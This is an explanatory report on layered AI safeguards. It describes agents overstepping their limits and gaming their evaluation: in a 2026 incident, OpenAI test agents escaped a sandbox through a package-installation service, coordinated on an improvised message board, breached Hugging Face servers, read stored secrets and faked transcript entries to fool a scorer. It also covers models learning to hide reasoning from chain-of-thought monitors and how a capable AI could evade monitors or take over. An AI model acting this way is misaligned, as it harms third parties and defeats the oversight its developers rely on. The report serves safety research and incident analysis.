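Developers use AI models in nearly every layer. One model may rate answers during training, another may grade the evaluation, and others may monitor the finished model and investigate alerts. These models often come from the same company, and some may be the same model, as the research agents and their reviewer were in the study by Chen and colleagues.

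The problem is clearest in software development. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers AI models that write a program, check it for security flaws and test it. If the models share a blind spot, the first may introduce a flaw that the second misses and the third never tests for. The paper describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five coding agents, which wrote 48 versions of the same program using 23 models and three programming languages. The versions still had substantial failures in common.

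Models can also inherit weaknesses from earlier models. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of previous ones, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a 2026 assessment by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. If an earlier model had learned to leave revealing thoughts out of its reasoning, a later model trained on its outputs might learn to do the same. The developers might then see nothing wrong in the later model's own training.

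Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper's suggested explanations include overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs. But part of the correlation was unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

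### How similar are language models' mistakes?

Comparing how often two models agree doesn't show whether they share blind spots, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that corrects for this, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

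CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability, averaged over all questions, that the two models pick the same option when each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same average accuracies as these two would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 if the models agree only as often as expected by chance, positive if they agree more often, and at most 1.

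Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 percent of questions and they would choose the same wrong option on about 0.3 percent, so they would agree on about 81.3 percent by chance. Now suppose both are right on 85 percent and they choose the same wrong option on 5 percent. They then agree on 90 percent, and CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Both models are wrong on 5 percent of questions, five times as often as if their errors were independent.

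Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from other developers. More capable models had higher CAPA, so their mistakes were more alike even after correcting for accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Using an alternative to the usual transformer design did not seem enough to avoid it.

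They also tested nine models as judges of free-text answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. Choosing a judge from another company removes the most obvious bias, but some bias may remain if the judge has gaps similar to those of the model it is judging.

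Similarity between models also reduced the benefit of weak-to-strong training. Across 12 pairs of models, the stronger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes differed from those of its weaker supervisor.

Kim and colleagues reached similar conclusions using more than 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

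The 60 percent figure is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often one model is wrong when the other is, so it is not a failure rate for a second layer. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead unrelated models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. After this correction, differences in how two models were produced still helped predict how strongly their failures correlate.

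Other studies find that the difficulty of the cases explains much of the correlation between safeguards' failures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defenses built around the same model, which were expected to fail together because of that model. Instead, 71 percent of the association between their failures came from how hard it was to elicit each harmful behavior from the undefended model, and the rest was no larger than differences between repeated attacks could explain. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that an earlier result of this kind was reproduced with pairs of AI judges. Their failures were positively correlated, but most of the correlation disappeared among cases of similar difficulty.

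Goel and colleagues, by contrast, found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain their trend. Their study is hard to compare with the others because it measured answers to exam questions, while the others measured defenses against misuse. None measured how often safeguards miss the same misaligned action by a capable agent.

The cause of the correlation matters for deciding which layer to add, though it doesn't change how many harmful actions get through. If layers fail together because their models share ancestry, a monitor built on an unrelated model should help. If they fail together because some cases are difficult, that monitor may fail on the same cases, and a safeguard that uses different information would be more useful. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that monitors relying on the same source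 of evidence can fail together.

If models with a shared ancestry fail together, the layers most likely to keep working are those that don't use a language model, such as network barriers, access limits and simple programs that enforce fixed rules. Human reviewers may also catch mistakes that the models share, unless they see only the cases an AI monitor passes on.

### Training and selecting against a monitor

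Layers that start out independent can become dependent through use. Suppose a model sometimes cheats on programming tasks and writes about it in its chain of thought. A monitor reads this reasoning, and the developers reduce the reward whenever the monitor flags cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it. If cheating improves its task score, silent cheating earns the highest reward.

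*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites findings by Baker and colleagues (2025) and several later groups that training against a monitor can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. When this happens, training hides the model's misbehavior from the monitor without removing it, so post-training and monitoring fail on the same cases.

Training can shape the chain of thought even when developers don't score it directly. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding final answers for looking good may also make the reasoning look good, since the same parts of the model help produce both. Developers might also use a monitor to find tasks on which models cheat, fix those tasks and train again. Over many rounds, the remaining cheating will tend to be the kind the monitor doesn't detect.

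Yan and Hewitt found that a faulty reward can damage monitoring even when the reward depends only on the final output. They trained three models on three tasks, with a correct reward for one version of each and a faulty reward for another. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the faulty reward favored answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare two answers that people liked equally, and the faulty reward favored choosing the one from Gemini. In the third, the faulty reward favored programs that passed some but not all of their tests.

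Models trained with faulty rewards did the wrong thing in 87 percent of cases on average, compared with 5 percent for the versions trained correctly. A monitor that read the task and the chain of thought flagged only 18 percent of the wrong outputs. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. The models had learned to produce the rewarded outputs while still reasoning about how to follow the prompt.

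The faulty reward therefore caused both training and chain-of-thought monitoring to fail. The monitor did not see the answers, so a check on the output could still have worked. A program that counts words would have caught every long answer. In real training, however, developers may not know that the reward is faulty or what to count.

Using tests to select models has a milder version of this effect. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidate models, 200 have an obvious flaw and 20 have a hidden one. A test catches 95 percent of the obvious flaws and 5 percent of the hidden ones. If developers discard every model that fails, 780 good models remain, along with 10 that have obvious flaws and 19 that have hidden ones. The test is well worth running because it cuts the share of flawed models from 22 percent to less than 4 percent.

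It has also made the next layer less effective. A second safeguard with the same strengths and weaknesses would miss about 13 percent of the original flawed models, but about 64 percent of the flawed models that passed the test, because most of those have hidden flaws. Repeatedly fixing a model until it passes is riskier than discarding it, since a fix might turn an obvious flaw into a hidden one.

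Developers can also train against a monitor by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI also discovered that some of its graders had been able to read chains of thought in about 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes.

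OpenAI found no measurable effect on the rewards these graders gave. The affected models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant, on a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, and judged that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the additional concern raised by the accident. But training involves so many episodes that an effect too small to measure in the rewards might still change the model. Redwood's reviewer estimated a roughly 3 percent chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning misaligned goals or other worrying things.

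Even in that case, the reviewer expected the chain of thought to reveal most attempts to do damage. The accident would have weakened the developers' evidence about the model's aims more than it weakened their ability to catch harmful acts.

### Commercial pressure

Commercial pressure can weaken every layer, and none of them could detect it. It may lead a developer to shorten evaluations, use a cheaper monitor, give a model wider access or release it before anyone has investigated a strange result. Each decision might seem minor to the person who makes it.

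Suppose three independent layers each fail 10 percent of the time, so all three fail together in 0.1 percent of cases. If a developer in a hurry lets each failure rate rise to 20 percent, the joint failure rate rises to 0.8 percent. Doubling each layer's failure rate makes harm eight times as likely to get through, even if the layers still fail independently in each case.

The pressure to skip a safety technique grows with its safety tax. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of building only AI systems no more capable than those of 2010, which would be safe but would give up so much that few developers would agree. They also doubt that private companies will pay for techniques such as Scientist AI, since a company that did could fall behind its competitors.

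*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses a possible "monitorability tax", the loss of performance or training efficiency that developers might have to accept to keep a model's reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer could go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training, which would mean giving up some of the improvement from that training.

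Companies are most likely to keep safeguards that are also good for business. They would use RLHF even if they had no concern about catastrophic risks, and they need strong network security to protect their models from thieves. They are more likely to drop expensive monitoring and strict isolation, because the main benefit of these safeguards is preventing an event that may never have happened to the company. Companies do sometimes accept delays for safety, as OpenAI did when it left training jobs paused while moving them to safer environments.

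The same organization also runs all the layers, so careless procedures can affect several of them at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally trained on chains of thought, and at each company the error reached more than one model before anyone found it. There is no evidence that commercial pressure caused these errors. Redwood Research expects such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI systems, which may overlook problems that their training never rewarded them for finding.

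## How did layered safeguards perform in the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had safety training, filters, isolation, monitoring and on-call staff, but the attack succeeded.

There are two detailed accounts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the safeguards and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents themselves. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, but the agreed scope of their investigation excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. The explanation of why the safeguards failed therefore comes almost entirely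 from OpenAI.

### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other in a service OpenAI provided for installing software, and that flaws in the same service let them reach the internet.

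Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

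The agents were mainly looking for clues about how ExploitGym was scored. They had already worked out the flags by another route, but after reading the paper describing the test, they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had, and the attack gained them nothing.

### Safety training

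Safety training should have made the agents unwilling to attack a company that had nothing to do with their task, but some of their other training had rewarded similar behavior. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident, it found that an agent assigned to recreate a software library without seeing the original had broken into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication both became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

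OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Another agent hesitated because its task did not cover Hugging Face, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in.

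Most of the agents were copies of one model, so they shared any flaw it had. The message board made this worse, because an agent that might have stopped on its own could read that its peers were continuing.

### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI's products have several safeguards that these agents lacked. Classifiers block dangerous hacking requests. Standing instructions, called system prompts, tell the model to stay within bounds. In a mode called auto-review, a second model checks risky actions before they take effect. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without these protections to measure the most its models could do. With the classifiers on, the results would partly have reflected how well the classifiers blocked hacking.

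In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt could make models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested. Wijk and colleagues also think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this.

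A hundredfold reduction in attackers is less decisive when tens of thousands of agents run at once. It would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent started the main message board. However, much of the attack depended on agents building on each other's discoveries, and seven agents might never have found each other.

OpenAI also did not use chain-of-thought monitoring in these evaluations, although it did for many of its frontier training runs and most internal coding work. Its absence is harder to justify than that of the classifiers, because a monitor that only alerts people does not stop an evaluation from measuring what a model can do.

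### Isolation

Without those layers, safety depended mostly on isolation. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and blocked direct connections to the internet. On July 9, its network controls stopped an agent that tried to connect directly. The agent then got around them through the software-installation service, which had some internet access to download packages. All the agents could reach this service, so its flaws broke their isolation from both the internet and each other.

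OpenAI had already repaired the service once. Earlier agents had gained administrator control of it in late June, and on July 4 their activity overloaded it. Responders took it offline, closed the route to administrator control and rebuilt it, which also happened to erase the message board. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the next day agents found another way to reach the internet and another way to leave messages. The repair had fixed a known flaw, but new agents still faced impossible tasks, shared a service and had a reason to look for more flaws.

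### Monitoring and human response

People at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. A second alert, on July 5, led to the repair, but the leaders responsible for that response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

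Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings weeks before the breach, and the company accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them. Detection had worked at least twice by the end of June, but the step from noticing a problem to stopping it failed, partly because one group's knowledge did not reach another.

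OpenAI's list of key events includes no further alert until July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure, where the security tool detected unusual account use. This alert would not have occurred if the agents had stopped after Hugging Face. Less than three hours after the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool.

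Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and was the first to disclose it, on July 16, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident, which helped the companies realize they were investigating the same attack.

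Chance may have helped too. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but could not identify it. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### Missing layers, separate faults or a common cause?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But the impossible tasks were a permanent part of the test, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had used message boards since May. These lasting conditions are closer to what James Reason called latent conditions than to his picture of holes that briefly line up. With so many agents searching for so long, it is not very surprising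 that some found a way through.

The layers failed for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Safeguard | Condition in July | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Weakened by rewards for cheating | Stop rewarding cheating, and reward agents for reporting impossible tasks |
| Classifiers, system prompts and auto-review | Not used in the evaluation | Use them where the test allows, and compensate elsewhere when it doesn't |
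| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Not used in the evaluation | Extend it to evaluations |
| Isolation | In place, but a shared service provided a way around it | Add barriers that don't depend on that service |
| Security monitoring | In place, but raised no recorded alert during the attack | Watch more kinds of activity |
| Human response | In place, but did not act on early warnings | Set rules for passing on warnings and stopping work |

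Much of the failure probably came from safeguards that weren't running. If three layers each miss 10 percent of harmful actions and fail independently, 0.1 percent of those actions get past all three. Switching off two layers raises this to 10 percent, a hundredfold increase even with no correlation between failures. The remedy is to run the safeguards that already exist. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation.

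The software flaws and the on-call staff's decision on June 27 look like separate faults, because correcting one would not have corrected the other.

OpenAI's approach to research was also a common cause of the failures. The company had concentrated its protections on its products and its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding, so the evaluation lacked several layers at once. This approach may also have influenced the on-call staff, since strange network activity is less alarming when it comes from a hacking test. To remove this cause, developers would have to treat tests of dangerous abilities as a high-risk use of a model, even when the model is not intended for release, because strengthening one layer would leave the cause in place.

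The agents also created a new dependence between layers, since a failure of isolation could make monitoring fail too if an escaped agent can alter the evidence a monitor reads. After breaking out of their containers (the isolated environments in which their code ran), some agents could make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, though all were small, obvious tests. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but they are hard to reconcile.

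### Replaying the attack

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through the monitoring system it described in October. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. That would have left plenty of time to stop the evaluation.

The timing depends on what counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on July 8 and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers about 76 hours later. The replay's lead of little more than 30 hours suggests a later starting point, perhaps the escape on July 9. If so, the result does not show whether the monitor would have caught the first unauthorized access.

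A larger weakness is that OpenAI tested its monitor on an attack it had already studied in detail. For its review of past training, the company had used what it learned from the incident to help its monitors recognize this kind of behavior. If the new system includes those improvements, the replay tested it on behavior it had been improved to catch. The test is still worth doing, because a monitor that missed a known attack would clearly be inadequate, but it provides little evidence of how often the monitor would catch an unfamiliar one.

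The replay also assumes that the agents would have behaved the same way under the new monitor. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and many worked hard to find ways to fool it. But they seemed uninterested in disguising their chain of thought, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read it. Agents that expected a monitor to read their reasoning might have written it differently.

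An early alert also has to be convincing. The June 27 alert was correct, but the people who investigated it let the evaluation continue. A fuller test would also run the monitor on many ordinary evaluations to measure how many false alarms responders would face for each real one.

### When another layer caught the problem

In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes what appears to be the same incident and dates it to September 20. In that account, the agent sent questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the affected run.

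The September incident is better evidence for the monitoring system than the replay, since the system had to detect a new event as it happened. Isolation failed in both July and September, but in September a monitor was running and people acted on its alert.

A fast agent with internet access can still do a lot in fifteen minutes, and a more harmful first action might have been over before anyone looked. A single detection is also weak evidence of a high detection rate, since a monitor that catches only half of all escapes has an even chance of catching any one of them. If escapes were independent and equally hard to detect, the monitor would have to catch 29 in a row before OpenAI could say with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 90 percent of them. Discouragingly, isolation also failed again after the company had spent two months strengthening it.

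Evaluations of GPT-6.1 Astra caught a problem that training had not fixed. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to the September Reuters report, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

This case generalizes only so far, for two reasons. First, the model failed its tests openly, whereas a deceptively aligned model would try to pass them. Second, withholding a model protects only the people outside the company who would have used it. The research model behind the July attack was never meant for release and caused the damage during an evaluation.

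Real use also exposed failures that evaluations had missed in OpenAI's model for long tasks. OpenAI then added a monitor that examines a whole session instead of single actions and can pause the session to ask the user whether to continue. The company says that evaluations based on such failures led to safer behavior in later use, so a failure caught by one layer helped improve another.

### What a few incidents can show

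These incidents show that several layers can fail in the same case, and that a working layer can make up for a broken one. Nobody can estimate from them how often layers fail together, because there are few of them and the number of opportunities for harm the safeguards faced is unknown. The problem is probably not confined to one company, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other developers' agents.

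Most of the information comes from OpenAI, the company whose safeguards failed. It gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand transcripts, but it set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the research model themselves. Because the transcripts were so long, the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. The team found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had misled them. Even this independent review therefore had some of the weaknesses of a monitor that is related to the model it watches.

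According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to find out, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the AI's behavior, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The agents were also easier to catch than some future systems might be. They were skilled hackers but not superhuman at overseeing their own safeguards, and they sometimes got in each other's way. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded the agents were trying to solve the evaluation and had no malicious intent. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about tampering with their transcripts were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Nothing in these accounts suggests a long-term hidden aim. An agent with such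 an aim would have had reason to avoid overloading a shared service or writing its plans where people could read them.

The most serious gap in the record is that it omits failures nobody detected. Running two monitors side by side would only partly solve this. Suppose one catches 20 incidents and the other 15, with 12 caught by both. If the monitors work independently and all incidents are equally easy to detect, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. The monitors caught 23 different incidents between them, so about two escaped both. But if there were also 20 incidents of a kind that neither monitor could recognize, the estimate would still be 25, when the true number was at least 43.

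## Does layering still work against a system more capable than its overseers?

A superhuman system trying to get past its safeguards would probably make fewer mistakes than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Whether more layers would stop it depends on how layers fail against a more capable opponent.

### Three models of an adversary

In the chance model, each layer has an independent chance of stopping an attempt, so the product rule applies. Each layer is less likely to stop a more capable adversary, but every added layer still helps.

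In the threshold model, a layer holds only if its strength exceeds the adversary's capability. Suppose three layers have strengths of 3, 5 and 4. An adversary of capability 4.5 gets past two of them, but the layer of strength 5 stops it. An adversary of capability 6 gets past all three every time. Ten more layers of strength 5 or less would not stop it, but a single layer of strength 7 would.

Developers don't know these strengths in advance, so they have a reason to build several layers even under the threshold model. Suppose they think each layer has an independent 30 percent chance of being strong enough to stop a particular system. With five layers, the chance that none is strong enough is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The arithmetic is the same as in the chance model, but here 17 percent is the chance that the whole stack is useless against this system, in which case the first serious attempt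 succeeds. Each layer is less likely to be strong enough against a more capable system. If the chance per layer is only 5 percent, the chance that all five are too weak is about 77 percent.

In the detection model, the adversary has to complete many steps without anyone noticing. To copy itself to an outside server, for example, an agent might have to find a software flaw, steal a password, move a large file and alter the logs. Even a monitor with only a 20 percent chance of catching the agent at each of ten independent steps would catch it about 89 percent of the time, because the agent's chance of getting through all ten unnoticed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

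This result depends on the steps being independent. Suppose the monitor can't recognize half of all possible plans at any step, and has a 40 percent chance per step of catching each of the others. Its average detection rate is still 20 percent per step, but about 50 percent of plans now go undetected through all ten steps. People also have to act on the monitor's alerts. Even with independent steps, if they act on only half of the alerts, the chance of stopping the agent falls to 10 percent per step, and it completes all ten steps 35 percent of the time.

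One stack can contain layers of all three kinds. A network barrier resembles the threshold model, since it either has a flaw the system can find and exploit or it doesn't. A tired human reviewer is closer to the chance model, since they might catch a bad action one day and miss it another. Monitoring over a long operation fits the detection model.

### Why failures might line up by choice

In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in each layer of defense open and close independently of what might pass through them. An intelligent adversary, however, can look for a path through the holes. Suppose a set of layers would let through one plan in a thousand. An adversary that chose a plan at random would almost always fail, but one that could predict which plans would work would need only one such plan to exist. Among 5,000 independent plans, the chance that at least one would work is 1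 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3 percent.

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) applies this argument to computer security. Any number of consumer-grade firewalls, antivirus programs and access controls might fail to stop a government's hackers, who can use software flaws nobody else has discovered. One highly secure layer would be better. Since budgets are limited, developers may have to choose between strengthening one layer and adding several weak ones. OscarD also warns that every added component makes a system harder to reason about and gives an attacker more interactions to exploit.

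OscarD still sees value in layering if developers can make the layers less correlated. Each layer could then be useful even with a small chance of blocking an attack, because it might also delay the attacker, use up its resources or reveal that an attack is under way. OscarD would prefer one strong, simple argument that a superintelligent system is aligned, but concedes that such arguments are hard to find and may contain unnoticed mistakes.

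The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) gives an example of an adversary that went around the defenses. France spent years fortifying most of its borders with the Maginot Line, but left gaps where it expected the terrain to slow an invader. It calculated that the German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give French troops time to respond. In 1940 the Germans crossed faster, while their air force kept French bombers away.

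Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers also can't test their defenses under the conditions that matter most. Commenters on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quote at length from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book and its online supplement. The book distinguishes the time before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone from the time after. Developers can learn from failures only before that point. Afterwards, the AI "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed."

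Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it can overpower its overseers to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would be a safe dictator of a country. One could first make him mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still overpower him, so his good behavior there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, a system with no realistic chance of taking over has less reason to try. Developers could simulate the opportunity, but they would need a reliable theory of how the system thinks to know whether the simulation had worked. They would also need to know how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable.

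A safeguard meant to correct other failures can fail too. *Irretrievability* describes how NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix problems from Earth. In 1982, an update intended to help the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not undo the mistake. An AI developer that relied on retraining a misaligned model would have a similar problem if the model could prevent the retraining.

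The pessimistic argument against relying on layers therefore has several premises:

- A future system, or a group of systems, will be able to defeat all the safeguards and the people behind them.
- It will have aims that give it a reason to do so.
- It will be able to tell a real opportunity from a test well enough to wait for one.
- The first serious failure may be irrecoverable, so developers can't use it to improve the safeguards.

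Someone who accepts all four can still agree that adding a layer makes a disaster somewhat less likely. Pessimists argue that the remaining risk would be too high to justify building the system.

### Secret and random safeguards

A system can plan a way past every layer only if it can predict how the layers will respond. Developers may keep some safeguards secret, and the system can't search for them without risking an alarm. Developers can also limit its computing power or memory, which would make it harder to plan an attack on the other safeguards.

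Keeping safeguards secret will probably become less useful as systems become more capable. A model may have learned about common safeguards from published research, including its own developer's descriptions of them. If it writes the developer's code, it may see the safeguards themselves or help build them. Critics of containment add that a system much better than people at understanding people could predict where they would put an alarm, or get them to unknowingly reveal its location.

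Random checks are harder to defeat. If a developer reviews 5 percent of actions and chooses them with a secure random number generator, greater intelligence doesn't help a system predict which ones. But the reviewer still has to recognize a harmful action, and may be much less capable than the system.

### The cost of failed attempts

Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection is more important than prevention. He quotes his former colleague Butler Lampson as saying that alarms rather than locks keep houses from being burgled. An attacker can keep sending dangerous requests to a model that only refuses them until one works, but if a monitor can detect the attacker, every request has to go unnoticed. Barak was mainly discussing people trying to misuse AI, but the argument also applies to an AI that tries to get past its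 safeguards.

Detecting failed attempts can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and failed attempts have no consequences. A system that tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose each failed attempt has a 20 percent chance of exposing the system, and the developers then shut it down for good. The chance that it ever succeeds falls to about 0.5 percent, however many times it tries.

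A more capable system would probably be harder to expose and more likely to succeed. If the chance of exposure falls to 1 percent per failed attempt, the system's chance of eventually succeeding rises to about 9 percent. If each attempt also has a 10 percent chance of success, that figure rises to about 92 percent. A system that could predict the outcome accurately might never make a failed attempt. The argument also assumes that the developers stop the system once they detect it, which OpenAI failed to do after the early warnings in 2026.

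### Repairing layers as capability grows

Like Google DeepMind, Barak expects capability to grow gradually, with no single moment when AI becomes generally capable. That would give developers time to repair their safeguards. He also thinks future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so lessons from today's models will still be relevant. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Irretrievability*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but expects them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then.

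Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a plan called Bumpers that relies on a related hypothesis about early AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). The hypothesis is that if such a system is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. This is easier to believe for early AGI than for systems far beyond human ability.

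Layers can provide warnings in the threshold model too. Suppose a stack has layers of strength 3, 4 and 5, and capability rises slowly from 2 to 6. Once capability passes 3, a system can get through the weakest layer but not the other two. If it tries, the developers learn that this layer is too weak while the others still hold. A single layer of strength 5 would give no such warning before it failed.

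Developers then have to make repairs quickly enough. In a simple example, the strongest layer starts with a strength of 5, while capability starts at 2 and rises by 1 with each generation of models. If repairs strengthen the layer by 0.8 per generation, capability catches up after 15 generations. If they add only 0.5, it catches up after six. Gradual progress can buy time for other measures, but it prevents failure only if the defenses improve at least as fast as the systems.

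*Irretrievability* uses the German invasion of France to argue that gradual change is not enough. German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France could not observe the first and rebuild its defenses before the next arrived. The essay also describes the Mars Observer, a probe NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The leading explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. Earlier probes and tests on Earth had made the mission more likely to succeed but had not reproduced those conditions.

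Warnings also depend on the system making an attempt before it can succeed. One participant in the discussion of Barak's non-review finds a long deception unlikely, and argues that AI systems will take on larger jobs over many generations, as a worker might move from intern to manager. People would see growing failures unless the systems hid their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. An early model would also have to wait for a much later one to act, and care whether that model succeeded. The participant can imagine developers explaining away the warnings, but they would then have missed many chances to prevent a disaster rather than just one.

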